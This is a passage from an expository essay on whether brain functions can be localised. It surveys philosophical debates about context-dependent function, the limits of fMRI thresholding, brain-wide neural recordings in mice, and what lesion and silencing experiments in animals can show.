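William Bechtel and Robert Richardson defended localisation in a 1993 book as a way of searching for mechanisms. On their account, which Ylikoski sets out in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, localisation is a shortcut that works quickly because it relies on strong assumptions, and it misleads researchers when those assumptions are false. The main assumption, based on an idea from Herbert Simon, is that the system is nearly decomposable, meaning that the properties of components depend more on interactions within subsystems than between them. Researchers can then study one subsystem at a time.

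The simplest hypothesis is a direct localisation, which assigns a whole ability to one part, as Gall did. Ylikoski concedes that even a correct one provides little understanding. It identifies which part produces the effect but not how, so researchers still have to explain how that part works. In a complex localisation, they split the ability into subtasks and then into simpler operations, and match each operation to a component. If a match fails, they have either split the task wrongly or not split it far enough. A failure can therefore teach them more than a success, if the hypothesis was simple enough for them to see what went wrong.

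This addresses part of Fodor's complaint. In a later letter, he contrasted a scientist who has a hypothesis with one who "only has a camera", and Bechtel and Richardson's strategy requires a hypothesis. Much of that hypothesis has to come from psychology, because researchers can't tell from anatomy alone which operations to look for.

Ylikoski accepts that one region may serve several functions and that one function may involve scattered regions. But he says localisation assumes that each component's function makes sense in isolation, which is false if an area's function depends on what the rest of the brain is doing. He also argues that nobody knows how to study a system that cannot be broken into parts, which is a good reason to try localisation first but not evidence that it will succeed.

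Nancy Kanwisher makes a bolder claim in her 2010 review, whose title calls functional specificity "a window into the functional architecture of the mind". If almost everyone has one region that responds selectively to faces and another that responds selectively to other people's thoughts, these may be among the parts into which the mind divides. Fodor had said he would care about a result like that. Researchers who map such regions also accept that finding them is only a start. *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions* treats their presence in virtually every neurotypical person as a reason to study what they compute and how they matter for behaviour.

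Klein argues in *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses* that inferring the mind's parts from selective brain regions also depends on how researchers divide up tasks. Kanwisher and colleagues took the face area's stronger response to faces than to houses as support for a specialised face module. Alumit Ishai and colleagues examined the same contrast and concluded that a single distributed process recognises both. The scans could not show which group was right, because the groups disagreed about whether recognising a face and recognising a house are different tasks or two versions of one.

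### One function, one computation or several

In a post on the iCog blog, the philosopher Daniel Burnston calls the view that localisation succeeds only if each brain area has one function of its own "absolutism". Most areas are active in many tasks, which makes this view hard to defend. One part of the left fusiform gyrus responds more to words than to checkerboards, so Cohen and colleagues concluded in 2000 that its function was to identify written words. Klein describes an objection by Cathy Price and Karl Friston that the region is also active when people name pictures or patches of colour, or read Braille. They proposed that its function is sensorimotor integration, which is abstract enough to cover all these cases. Klein replies that nearly all of the cortex does this at some level of abstraction, so sensorimotor integration cannot explain why reading activates this region rather than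 another.

He compares the region to a piston in a diesel truck. Usually the piston compresses fuel and air until the mixture explodes, then passes the power to the crankshaft. When the driver applies the engine brake, the wheels drive the piston instead, and it slows the truck by compressing air. The ignition system and valve timing determine which it does. A description broad enough to cover both cases, such as "it speeds the truck up, slows it down or keeps it steady", also applies to everything else under the bonnet.

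Klein and Burnston are contextualists, who hold that an area's function can change with its circumstances, including what the rest of the brain is doing. Burnston's main example is the middle temporal area (MT) of the visual cortex, which textbooks describe as an area for motion because its cells respond to particular directions and speeds. But Burnston's *Getting over Atomism* reports that 94% of MT cells are also selective for depth, responding to small differences between the images in the two eyes. These responses predict how far away an animal judges an object to be, much as MT's motion responses predict its judgements of motion.

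Suppose one of these cells fires most for leftward movement and for near objects, and it is now firing fast. The firing alone doesn't show whether the cell is signalling movement or nearness. It is presumably signalling depth if the scene is still, and motion if the scene is moving but the images in the two eyes match. Splitting MT into a motion part and a depth part would not remove the ambiguity, because the same cells do both.

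Regions that receive MT's output have to respond to it differently in each case. One proposed mechanism is multiplexing, in which the timing of a cell's firing relative to background electrical rhythms distinguishes one signal from another. Two identical bursts of firing could then have different effects elsewhere, depending on the accompanying rhythm.

Under contextualism, MT still differs from its neighbours. Another visual area, V4, also responds to colour, moving edges and depth, but in different conditions, and it can represent bumps that stick out towards the viewer, which MT cannot. Burnston uses this point against holists such as Silberstein and Anthony Chemero, who argue that when a system's parts interact in complex ways, researchers cannot explain the system by assigning functions to its parts. He replies that they still can, as long as different areas do different things within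 a given context.

Computational absolutists accept that an area handles different information at different times but hold that it always performs the same computation. Burnston counts Rathkopf among them. In *Computational neuroscience and localized neural function* (2016), Burnston objects that modellers have built several models of different aspects of MT, but no single model that covers them all. For instance, Nishimoto and Gallant modelled MT's responses to films that showed both eyes the same images, so their model doesn't predict MT's responses to depth. A more general computation, such as normalisation, occurs in so many areas that it would not distinguish MT from the others.

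The lack of a single model so far does not prove that there is no single computation. De Wit and Matheson (2022), in *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience*, add that researchers can never rule out that an area computes something else in behaviours they have not studied or skills they cannot foresee. This shows that nobody could be certain of having found an area's only computation, but there might still be one. Burnston's more modest argument is harder to answer. Even if every area performed the same basic computation, an explanation of what MT does in a particular case would still have to include the details of that case.

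Barack (2024) defends a middle position in *Context and Neural Function*, distinguishing what an area is competent to do from what it does on a given occasion. MT remains competent to signal motion when nothing is moving, so its competences don't have to change with the scene.

The nucleus accumbens, a structure involved in desire and fear, is harder for Barack to accommodate. Reynolds and Berridge injected rats there with a drug that disrupts excitatory signals, then put them in quiet, home-like surroundings, neutral ones, or noisy ones with loud rock music. At many sites in the middle of the structure, the drug made rats eat and drink in the home-like surroundings but behave fearfully in the noisy ones. Barack can say that such a site has the same competence throughout, but only if he describes that competence in terms of context, as producing desire in one setting and dread in the other.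 He also accepts that some changes in the surrounding network could remove a competence altogether.

### How much of the remainder a function depends on

On all of these views, researchers who describe what an area does have to mention something outside it. It doesn't follow that an explanation of one function must account for every other region, because an area's role may depend on only some of them.

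A description of what the piston does has to include the valves and the ignition, because changing them turns the piston from a source of power into a brake. The headlights don't affect what the piston does. The cooling system keeps the piston working but doesn't determine whether it supplies power or brakes, so it is a background condition.

Suppose that a brain area has two roles and that each of 100 other regions can be active or quiet. Together, those regions have 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. If only one region switches the area's role, a description needs two cases, one for when that region is active and one for when it is quiet. If the role depends on two regions, the description needs four cases. It becomes unmanageable only if the role depends on many regions in ways that nobody can summarise.

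Finding the switch may take much more work than describing it. If either of two regions is enough to keep the area in one role, silencing them one at a time won't reveal the role of either, as with A and B in the three-part system. A short description of an area's function may therefore rest on evidence about many regions it doesn't mention.

Researchers may not have to trace every influence on MT back to its source. A distant region can change MT's activity only by changing the signals that reach it or the state of its tissue, so describing those local conditions may be enough to predict how MT will respond. That description may not be enough to identify MT's role, which also depends on where its output goes. Barack gives the example of the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct both eye movements and visual attention. The same cells in its middle layers signal a location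 for either purpose, possibly with the same inputs, and their interactions with the rest of the network determine which purpose the signal serves.

Klein treats an area's context as the network of regions it is working with at the time. If researchers know what an area does in one network, they can infer that it is doing the same thing when that network is active again. But they usually infer which network is active from the task, and tasks that look alike may engage different networks.

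Researchers can test whether a proposed mental function is distinct from others. Klein describes a study by Lenartowicz and colleagues, who used published imaging results to compare the patterns of brain activity for several supposed components of cognitive control. Most of the patterns were fairly distinct, but the pattern for task switching was hard to tell apart from the others. Task switching may therefore not be a separate function that can be localised.

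How many regions set the context for a given area is an empirical question. In one experiment that de Wit and Matheson describe, people watched videos while looking out for either humans or vehicles, and the tuning of almost every region of the cortex shifted depending on which they were looking for. This is evidence that many regions are sensitive to context, but it doesn't show that many regions determine the context for each one. The experimenters varied only the viewer's goal, and a single signal sent widely through the brain could have caused all of the shifts.

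De Wit and Matheson also argue that context affects what counts as a part. In their analogy, an explanation of a high five treats the whole hand as the relevant part, but an explanation of how soft material feels refers to segments of single fingers. They cite a study in which the boundaries between functional brain regions were consistent within a condition but shifted between conditions. Experts also disagree about the boundaries of well-known areas. De Brigard and Gessell describe a survey of 159 specialists in the neurobiology of language, only half of whom chose the most common definition of Broca's area. If de Wit and Matheson are right, there is no single list of regions for an explanation to cover, and researchers have to work out the relevant parts for each phenomenon.

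Burnston recommends assuming that any description of an area's function may need additions. When researchers study an area in a new context, they should start by assuming that it performs one of its known functions, then check whether it does that, does something new or contributes nothing. They can establish that MT signals depth in a still scene without describing the regions for hearing or balance, though this doesn't show that MT signals only motion and depth.

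## What recordings from the whole brain show

After studying one brain area in a new context, a researcher still knows little about the several hundred others. The most direct way to learn about them is to record from the whole brain during a single task. Researchers have scanned people this way since the 1990s and can now record individual neurons across most of the mouse brain. Both methods reveal activity related to simple tasks in far more places than the usual pictures of the brain suggest. Establishing whether all those places contribute to the task is harder.

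### How a scan becomes a few bright spots

An fMRI scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, about 50,000 of them if each is three millimetres wide. Researchers test every voxel separately for a difference between two conditions, such as looking at faces and looking at houses. Even if the conditions made no difference anywhere, tests with a one in 20 chance of a false alarm would flag about 2,500 voxels. Researchers therefore set a much stricter threshold and colour only the voxels that pass it. The rest of the brain appears in grey, as if the conditions made no difference there.

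Other processing steps also hide activity. Stelzer, Lohmann and colleagues (2014), in *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*, explain that researchers usually blur each scan first to reduce noise. With a blur only two voxels wide, more than 90% of a voxel's signal comes from its neighbours, so a small patch of activity fades into the inactive tissue around it. Many researchers also ignore active voxels unless they form a large enough cluster. In one simulation by Stelzer and colleagues, a cluster needed more than about 80 voxels to count. By their estimate, that much cortex contains tens of millions of neurons, roughly as many as a whole mouse brain.

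Averaging across people removes activity that only some of them share. Stelzer and colleagues describe a study that scanned the same people twice, months apart, while they retrieved memories. Each person's two maps were fairly similar, but maps from different people differed much more, so the activity they didn't share was probably not just noise. Averaging can also make activity seem common to the whole group when it isn't. In a simulated group of 20, a location could easily pass the threshold when only half the group responded there.

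Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, show how thresholding affects a real result. Their volunteers did a flanker task, which involves responding to a central symbol while ignoring distracting ones beside it. With a standard threshold, one slice of the brain contained a single bright cluster, in a groove of the right parietal lobe, so the task seemed to involve only the right side. When the researchers faded the weaker results instead of deleting them, a similar but weaker response appeared on the left, along with many others elsewhere. They also made alternative maps, including one with the opposite response on the left and one that looked like an artefact, and all of them looked the same after standard thresholding.

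A voxel can fail the test because the task doesn't affect it or because the data are too noisy to reveal the effect. Suppose that a task changes activity in 100 regions and that a study has a one in five chance of detecting each change. The study would detect changes in about 20 regions. A second such study would also detect about 20, but only about four regions would appear in both. Readers might conclude that the task involves only four regions, or that the findings don't replicate. *The Hidden Landscape of Missed Effects in Human Functional Neuroimaging* (2026) points out that researchers have worried much more about failed replications than about how missed effects distort their estimates of how much of the brain a task involves.

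The chance of missing an effect depends on how the effects are distributed. *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* (Cremers, Wager and Yarkoni, 2017) simulated links between brain activity and differences among people, first with strong effects in a few places and then with weak effects spread widely. Samples of 20 to 30 people, which were common at the time, had very little chance of detecting the weak, widespread effects. If effects in the brain were weak and widespread, typical studies would still produce maps with a few isolated spots.

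Researchers can detect more effects if they accept less precision about where those effects are. *Improving power in functional magnetic resonance imaging by moving beyond cluster-level inference* used data on brain connections from 1,000 people doing seven tasks, and found that localising methods missed substantially more true effects than simple methods that looked for broad ones. An extreme version of this trade-off is Higher Criticism, which checks whether a large set of tests contains more low *p*-values than chance would produce. *Seeing more than the Tip of the Iceberg* (Sundermann, Pfleiderer and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that applied it to 22,366 measures of connectivity in older people. The researchers could reject the hypothesis that none of the measures was related to how much people worried, but this test alone could not identify which ones were. Similarly, someone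 could have good evidence that some of the remainder is active without being able to name an active region.

Researchers need a different kind of test to support the claim that a region does not respond. *Providing Evidence for the Null Hypothesis in Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Masharipov, Knyazeva and colleagues, 2021) recommends deciding how small a change would be negligible, then calculating the probability that the real change is smaller than that. A voxel counts as "not activated" only if this probability is high. *Evidence for non-selective response inhibition in uncertain contexts* uses this method. It labels a voxel "low-confidence" if the data favour neither "activated" nor "not activated", and draws no inference from it. An ordinary map colours "low-confidence" and "not activated" voxels the same grey. However, even a confident "not activated" label refers only to the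 average change, and Haxby and colleagues found that the pattern of weak responses can carry information.

### Scanning the same person 500 times

Another way to find weak responses is to collect far more data. In a typical experiment, around 20 people do a task a few dozen times each. In 2012 Javier Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues scanned only three people, but each did the same task 500 times, according to the magazine Discover. Random noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of repetitions, so the smallest response that 500 repetitions can reveal is about a quarter the size of the smallest that 30 can.

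Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues had three people do a simple task that combined a visual stimulus with a task to control attention. Activity changed in time with it in over 95% of the brain, according to *BOLD Connectivity Dynamics*, a project page of the US National Institute of Mental Health. A standard analysis looks for one expected shape, in which the signal rises when the task starts and falls when it stops. The researchers allowed for other shapes and found that they varied a lot from region to region. When they grouped voxels by the shape of their response, the groups matched known anatomy, were symmetrical across the hemispheres and recurred in all three people, which would be unlikely if the responses were noise.

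They concluded that fMRI maps look sparse because of noise and overly strict models, not because brain function is localised. Their explanation for the sparse maps is convincing, and Benjamin Thyreau and colleagues also found responses in nearly the whole brain when they analysed scans of 1,326 people. But widespread responses don't show that function isn't localised. If regions respond to the same task in different ways, they may well be doing different jobs, and some may be doing nothing that matters for the task.

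In these studies "the brain" meant grey matter, which contains most of the neurons' cell bodies. In *Whole-brain, gray and white matter time-locked functional signal changes with simple tasks*, Schilling, Li and colleagues (2023) also examined white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect regions. They scanned 15 people, 12 of them in each of five conditions: watching a flashing checkerboard, having the left or right palm brushed, and tapping the fingers of the left or right hand. Each condition alternated 30 seconds of the task with 30 seconds without it, seven times. Any signal that followed the task would repeat once a minute, and they tested whether that rhythm was stronger than in scans of people at rest.

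Schilling and colleagues found responses in nearly all of the 164 grey-matter regions and 22 white-matter pathways, including ones that nobody expected to play a role. The strongest responses were still in areas already linked to each task, such as the back of the brain for the checkerboard. The study left open whether the widespread changes came from neurons or from some link between the blood supplies of different regions. Researchers also disagree about what an fMRI signal in white matter measures. Either way, a criterion that counts nearly all the tissue as active during finger tapping is little help in choosing which parts an explanation of finger tapping should include.

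### One task in 139 mice

Recordings of neurons' electrical pulses avoid the uncertainty about blood flow. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration among neuroscience groups in Europe and the United States, used them to survey the mouse brain. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 12 laboratories, which trained 139 mice on one task with standardised equipment.

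A mouse rests its front paws on a small wheel in front of a screen. A striped patch appears on the left or right, and the mouse has to turn the wheel to bring the patch to the centre. It gets a drop of water if it succeeds, and a burst of noise and a delay if it turns the wheel the wrong way. The patch ranges from bold to invisible. In blocks of 20 to 100 trials, it appears on one side 80% of the time, so a mouse that notices can make a good guess when it sees nothing. The mice chose correctly on about 81% of trials overall and on about 59% of those with an invisible patch.

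The team inserted 699 Neuropixels probes, thin needles with hundreds of recording sites, along a grid that covered one side of the brain. The probes passed through 279 areas and detected 621,733 units, each a series of pulses that appears to come from one neuron or several close together. Only 75,708 units passed strict tests for being a single, well-isolated neuron. The main analyses used 62,857 of these, in the 201 areas with enough data. A mouse brain has around 70 million neurons, so the well-isolated ones are about one in a thousand.

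Meshulam and colleagues looked for signals related to the patch, the mouse's choice, the movement of the wheel and the reward or noise at the end. One method was decoding, in which a statistical model learns to predict something, such as which side the patch was on, from the activity in an area. Decoding can find signals spread thinly over many neurons, but it can mistake one signal for another when the two usually occur together. The mice were right on 81% of trials, so a decoder could predict the side of the patch 81% of the time from an area that signalled only their choice. The researchers therefore also compared each neuron's activity between trials that differed in the side of the patch but were otherwise alike.

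In that stricter comparison, only 0.5% of neurons distinguished left patches from right ones during the first tenth of a second. The share was no more than about 10% even in the visual cortex, possibly because many neurons there respond to other parts of the visual field. The signal appeared in the visual part of the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, after about 34 milliseconds. It reached the primary visual cortex at about 42 milliseconds and several midbrain and hindbrain areas at 100 to 120. The signal looked more widespread in another analysis, which pooled neurons from all the mice and found some difference between left and right patches in 104 areas.

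Signals related to the choice were more common. In the tenth of a second before the wheel moved, the activity of 4% of neurons differed between left and right turns. Some of the strongest signals were in the hindbrain, midbrain and cerebellum, while those in many cortical areas were relatively weak. The researchers could decode the speed of the wheel from 163 of the 201 areas, and whether the mouse had been rewarded from nearly all of them. But mice also lick up their water when rewarded, and activity in many areas then rose and fell about ten times a second, closely following the licking. Meshulam and colleagues suspect that much of the apparent reward signal reflects this movement.

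They still conclude that their data rule out any model in which only a limited set of systems supports the behaviour. That goes further than the recordings allow. The researchers accept that the choice signals may include copies of the motor command, and that they cannot tell whether each system makes its own contribution. An area that received such a copy would signal the choice before the wheel moved, even if it had no part in making the choice or turning the wheel. They are more cautious about areas where they found no signal, warning that their simple analyses could have missed one and that densely packed neurons are harder to separate.

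### Movement signals and larger samples

Movement signals are easier to interpret when researchers know whether the signals come before or after the movement. In *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 50,000 neurons in mice. The mice heard a high or low tone, waited 1.2 seconds and then licked left or right. The researchers filmed them at 300 frames a second and used the video to predict each neuron's activity.

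Movement signals were widespread but uneven. One method explained about 18% of the variation in activity in the medulla, a part of the brainstem that controls the face and tongue, but only about 10% in the midbrain. Activity in the medulla tended to match later video frames better than earlier ones, as expected if the medulla helps produce the movements. Activity that matches earlier frames is more likely to reflect sensation caused by moving. The amount of activity that seems related to movement also depends on the method. A neural network that worked directly from the video explained about four times as much of the variation as a model that tracked only the nose, tongue and jaw.

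Movement-related activity also makes other signals harder to interpret. Animals often make small movements that the task doesn't require, and these can differ depending on the choice they are about to make. A neuron that seems to signal a decision may therefore be responding to a whisker twitch.

*Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication* (Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) tests a probe with four times as many recording channels as the previous model. The researchers used two probes at once to record an average of 1,139 neurons per session from mice that licked at a spout as it moved through seven positions. They analyzed more than 20 regions and could decode every variable they measured, such as tongue position, from most of them. Decoding was better when they had recorded more neurons, so a region may show no detectable signal because researchers have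 recorded too few of its neurons. But the number of neurons did not explain why decoding worked better in some regions, especially in sensory and motor cortex, so the differences between regions seem to be real.

A map can also depend on the animals' strategy. In *Strategy-dependent causal relationships between large-scale cortical activity and perceptual decisions*, Mohammadi, Pillow and colleagues (2026) found that frontal regions signalled mice's choices more strongly when the mice were following the evidence than when they were favouring one side. Averaging over both strategies would hide this difference.

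### The case against localisation

Noble, Curtiss and colleagues (2024) argue in *The tip of the iceberg* that human brain research relies too heavily on localisation. Like Klein and Burnston, they hold that most regions have several roles, which depend on context. They add that different systems can support the same function.

Their most original argument is about methods. Standard analyses detect only the regions that respond most strongly, although the response may cover most of the brain. Researchers then target those regions in their next studies and analyse the data in the same way. Decades of agreement about which regions matter could therefore come partly from repeating the same selection. This is a good reason not to count each new study of a familiar region as independent evidence that other regions can be ignored.

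Noble and colleagues conclude that at least partial holism, the view that some mental processes can be understood only by considering much of the brain at once, should be taken more seriously. They don't accept Lashley's idea that areas are interchangeable. They expect specialised circuits for early sensory processing and quick automatic reactions, and they acknowledge that studying an area in relative isolation is sometimes useful.

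They also make a philosophical argument from the fact that different computers can run the same program. If different brain processes can likewise produce the same mental process, the mental process can't be identical to any one of them. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that much of the brain takes part on any given occasion. When a particular computer runs the program, it uses particular chips, and someone could still ask which ones.

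The main reply to the argument from widespread activity is that activity can spread further than the computation does. A person doing a task becomes more alert, moves slightly, and expects each trial to start at a certain time, and any of these could affect much of the brain. In *Task-related activity in human visual cortex*, volunteers attended to a small pattern on one side of their view. This should mainly have affected a small patch of visual cortex in the opposite hemisphere, but activity rose and fell with the timing of the task throughout the visual cortex on both sides, including areas that received no input from the pattern.

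In mice, the general influence is often movement. *Constructing mesoscale functionomics by neural dynamics subspace clustering* describes an experiment in which mice licked after one sound and held back after another. The researchers divided the imaged activity into 15 functional clusters. The largest component in every cluster mostly followed the animal's spontaneous body movements.

But widespread activity may still be useful. *Task-related hemodynamic responses in human early visual cortex* studied the same kind of response on the side of the visual cortex that received no stimulus, and found that it changed with task difficulty and with how well people performed. The response may help people perform by preparing the cortex for the next trial, or it may only be a side effect of effort. Both possibilities fit the recordings, so widespread activity alone cannot settle the dispute between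 holists and localisers.

### Information the brain contains and information it uses

Decoding information from a region doesn't show that the rest of the brain uses it, even though decoding seems to offer stronger evidence because it detects specific information rather than general arousal. Similarly, a thermometer on a car's exhaust pipe would indicate how hard the engine is working, but the heat of the pipe doesn't turn the wheels. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* distinguishes between the experimenter and the cortex as the receiver of the information.

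One way to separate the two is to check whether the information in a region is related to what people get right and wrong. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* discusses a study in which Williams and colleagues did this for early visual cortex, which is laid out like a map of the visual scene, and the lateral occipital complex, a region further along the visual pathway that responds to objects. The patterns of activity in both regions contained information about the category of object people were viewing, but only the pattern in the lateral occipital complex was stronger when people answered correctly than when they made a mistake.

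This makes it more likely that people relied on the pattern in the lateral occipital complex, but it doesn't prove it, because paying closer attention could have improved both the pattern and the answers. The result also doesn't make early visual cortex irrelevant to recognising objects, since much of the input to the lateral occipital complex comes through it. It suggests only that the pattern the experimenters decoded from early visual cortex did not limit how well people did. A region can contribute to a task through activity that a decoder doesn't use, even if the activity it does use makes no difference to the task.

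### What a recording can rule out

The three-part system shows why better recordings would not remove this problem. In the version where C is active but has no effect, a perfect recording would show that all three parts are active but not that C is irrelevant to the output. If B is a spare that starts only when A fails, B is silent and looks irrelevant while A works, even though it would maintain the output if A failed.

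Timing allows some firmer conclusions. If a mouse starts to turn the wheel 150 milliseconds after the patch appears, a signal that first arises at 200 milliseconds can't have started that turn. The region that produced the signal may still have contributed something else earlier. The signal and movement times also have to come from the same trials, because a signal that seems late on average may still come before the movement on slow trials.

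A complete recording could show that a region does not account for the difference between left and right trials, if everything the region sent to the rest of the brain were the same on both. The region might still be a background condition, or it might supply a constant push to one side, so that changing it would change some choices. But nobody has such a recording. When researchers record one neuron in a thousand and find no signal in a region, they can say only how strong or how common a signal would have to be for them to detect it. To find out which of the active regions matter, they have to change what those regions do.

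## What damaging or silencing one region shows

Neuroscientists can lesion or silence a brain region, or they can study people with brain damage from a stroke or injury. If people with damage to one region can no longer do something, the natural inference is that the region used to do it.

That inference is weak because brain damage tends to make difficult things harder, so someone who can name tools after a stroke but can't recognise faces may just find faces more difficult. Bell and Bultitude (2018), in *Methods matter*, describe the usual remedy, the double dissociation. Researchers look for damage to one area that impairs ability A but not B, and damage to another that impairs B but not A. If recognising faces were simply harder than naming tools, nobody should lose the ability to name tools while still recognising faces.

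A double dissociation is good evidence that the two abilities don't depend on exactly the same tissue. It is weaker evidence about what either area does, because damage to an area that only passed signals to the part that recognises faces would produce the same pattern. It also compares only two areas, so it doesn't show what the others contribute.

Strokes follow the blood supply rather than the boundaries between brain areas, so they rarely damage only the area that a researcher wants to study. Researchers also tend to test patients days, weeks or years after the damage, when the brain may have reorganised. Researchers who work with animals can choose where and when to cause damage, but they can still damage more than they intend.

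Bell and Bultitude recount how this once misled researchers about memory. Surgeons had removed much of the inner part of both temporal lobes from a patient, HM, who afterwards had great difficulty forming new memories. The operation took large parts of the hippocampus and the amygdala, so Mishkin removed these structures from monkeys by suction. Losing either one impaired the monkeys' memory for objects only mildly, while losing both impaired it badly, which looked like a clear case of redundancy. But to reach them he had to damage the neighbouring rhinal cortex. Later experimenters found that damage to the rhinal cortex alone caused a similar memory loss. When they destroyed the hippocampus and amygdala with a toxin that spared the rhinal cortex, the monkeys had no deficit.

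Nerve fibres that merely pass through a region cause a similar problem. Monkeys whose orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes, is removed by suction struggle to adjust when an experimenter changes which object brings a reward. They adjust normally if a toxin instead kills the region's cells and leaves the passing fibres intact. Rudebeck and colleagues found that the difficulty also appeared when they used suction on only a small part of the region, chosen to cut those fibres. The region does have a role of its own, since monkeys with either kind of full lesion kept choosing a food after eating their fill of it.

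### Silencing one region can disable another

Temporary silencing gives the brain less time to reorganise than permanent damage does, and some methods spare fibres passing through the region. Bell and Bultitude consider it the best way to see the immediate effect of losing a region. But Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, found that it can cause a deficit that wrongly suggests the silenced region performs the impaired function.

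Researchers trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Each rat developed its own precise sequence of paw movements, and earlier experiments had shown that rats kept this skill after losing their motor cortex. But when the researchers injected muscimol, a drug that stops neurons firing for a few hours, into the motor cortex of five trained rats, their performance collapsed, even though the drug reached far less tissue than the lesions had destroyed. The researchers later removed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and ten days after that it performed as well as it had before.

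To find out why, Otchy and colleagues turned to zebra finches, because more is known about the circuits behind their song. An adult male sings one learned song. A region called HVC generates its timing, and a smaller region, Nif, sends HVC excitatory signals. The researchers destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds. The birds started singing again two days later, and their songs were nearly unchanged. The researchers injected muscimol into Nif in another five birds. These birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds, or of adults without an HVC. The same dose injected just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug leaking into HVC could not explain the change in song.

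The researchers then recorded from HVC while they destroyed Nif on one side. They destroyed more than 80% of it in four of 11 birds. Activity in HVC dropped sharply and recovered over the following hours. Some of the first songs were badly degraded, but the birds sang normally by the second day, and HVC activity during song had returned to its earlier pattern by the third.

Otchy and colleagues showed how this could happen with a simple model of HVC as a chain in which each group of neurons sets off the next. Without the extra excitation from Nif, many neurons failed to fire and the chain often stopped early. Once the model neurons had adjusted their own excitability, the chain ran to the end again. On this account, HVC needs a certain level of input from Nif but doesn't get the song from it.

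The birds with lesions on both sides didn't sing between surgery and recovery, so they can't have relearned the song by practising. But another region that feeds HVC could have taken over from Nif. Trusel, Zuo and colleagues tested this in *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* (2025) by destroying Nif, two of HVC's other main inputs, and a fourth region in a separate part of the song system, all in the same birds. The song worsened briefly and then returned to its earlier form. Because the researchers removed several regions at once, this recovery is direct evidence about the remainder.

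Not everyone trusted the lesion result over the silencing result. *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015) reports that the difference did not surprise Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics, which makes neurons respond to light so that experimenters can switch them on or off within milliseconds. He thought that the brain works on several timescales and that any one manipulation may reveal only part of what is going on.

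Damaging one region can also disturb distant ones. In *Focal neocortical lesions impair distant neuronal information processing*, Wahlbom, Enander and colleagues (2019) applied eight patterns of electrical stimulation to one digit of anaesthetised rats and tried to identify each pattern from the response of single neurons in the touch area of the cortex. After they damaged a distant part of the cortex, the neurons fired as often as before, but the accuracy of identification fell from 30.9% to 24.2%. Guessing would have given about 6%.

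The researchers suggest that all processing in the cortex may depend on widespread interactions. Recordings from 22 neurons soon after the damage are limited evidence for such a broad claim. Activity in HVC was also abnormal soon after damage, but it recovered within days.

### When losing a region changes little

The opposite error is a false negative, in which losing a region that matters barely changes an animal's behavior. A well-known example concerns saccades, the quick jumps the eyes make from one target to another. According to *Effects of frontal eye field and superior colliculus ablations on eye movements* (Schiller, True and Conway, 1979), two parallel pathways control saccades, one through the frontal eye fields in the cortex and one through the superior colliculus in the midbrain. Disrupting either pathway alone had only subtle effects, but disrupting both abolished control of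 saccades.

In one test, monkeys picked pieces of apple out of slots in a board while experimenters tracked their eyes. MIT's *The Neural Control of Visually Guided Eye Movements* describes relatively small deficits when monkeys lost either structure on both sides. Monkeys that had completely lost both structures made almost no eye movements towards things they saw, but they still found the apple with their hands and ate it.

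An experimenter who removed one structure at a time could easily have concluded that neither was important, as with A and B in the three-part system. But the two structures are not fully interchangeable. Schiller and Chou (1998), in *The effects of frontal eye field and dorsomedial frontal cortex lesions*, gave monkeys a harder test, with two or more targets that appeared at slightly different times. On this test, losing the frontal eye fields alone caused large and long-lasting deficits that the earlier tests had been too easy to reveal.

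Bell and Bultitude describe an experiment in which researchers temporarily numbed the superior colliculus and then electrically stimulated the frontal eye field. This stimulation normally makes the eyes move, but about half the time it produced no movement, and the saccades that did occur landed in unusually variable places. Bell and Bultitude infer that one pathway can replace the other only after the brain has had time to reorganise. Another possible explanation, consistent with what happened in the finches, is that numbing the colliculus briefly disabled the brainstem circuits that both pathways use. Recording from those circuits during the silencing could help decide between the two explanations.

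Some compensation is much faster. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) studied a frontal area in mice. In the seconds before a movement, activity there differs depending on which movement the mouse is about to make. After they silenced much of this area on one side of the brain, the activity specific to the coming movement soon returned, but it did not return after they silenced both sides. They also cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the hemispheres, and found that each side could maintain the preparatory activity without the other. Each hemisphere therefore holds its own copy of the plan, and the intact copy normally corrects the disturbed one.

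The other hemisphere can also change what it does over several days. In *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex*, researchers repeatedly silenced part of the frontal cortex on one side. On the first day, this severely impaired the mice's movements towards the opposite side. Later, the same silencing had little effect, and more neurons in the untouched hemisphere had begun to signal those movements. When the researchers silenced that hemisphere as well, the impairment returned. Language models show a comparable effect called self-repair, which requires no growth or relearning.

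An animal may perform normally weeks after an operation because the lost region never contributed, because another part of the brain could already do the same job, or because other tissue has since learned it. The animal may also have a deficit that nobody has tested for. In *A robust role for motor cortex*, Lopes, Nogueira and colleagues (2023) had rats without a motor cortex cross an obstacle course. On many measures the rats did as well as intact ones over repeated trials, but they were clearly impaired when the obstacles unexpectedly collapsed under them, and the lever-pressing experiments did not test the animals with surprises of this kind.

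Results also vary between species, so a region that one species can do without may be essential in another. At a medical congress in London in 1881, Goltz presented a dog that could walk and avoid obstacles despite large lesions of its cortex, and David Ferrier presented a monkey paralysed on one side by a small lesion of the motor cortex. According to Lopes and colleagues, losing the motor cortex is devastating in humans, but rats, cats and dogs keep most of their movements without any cortex.

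### Why lesion maps can point to the wrong place

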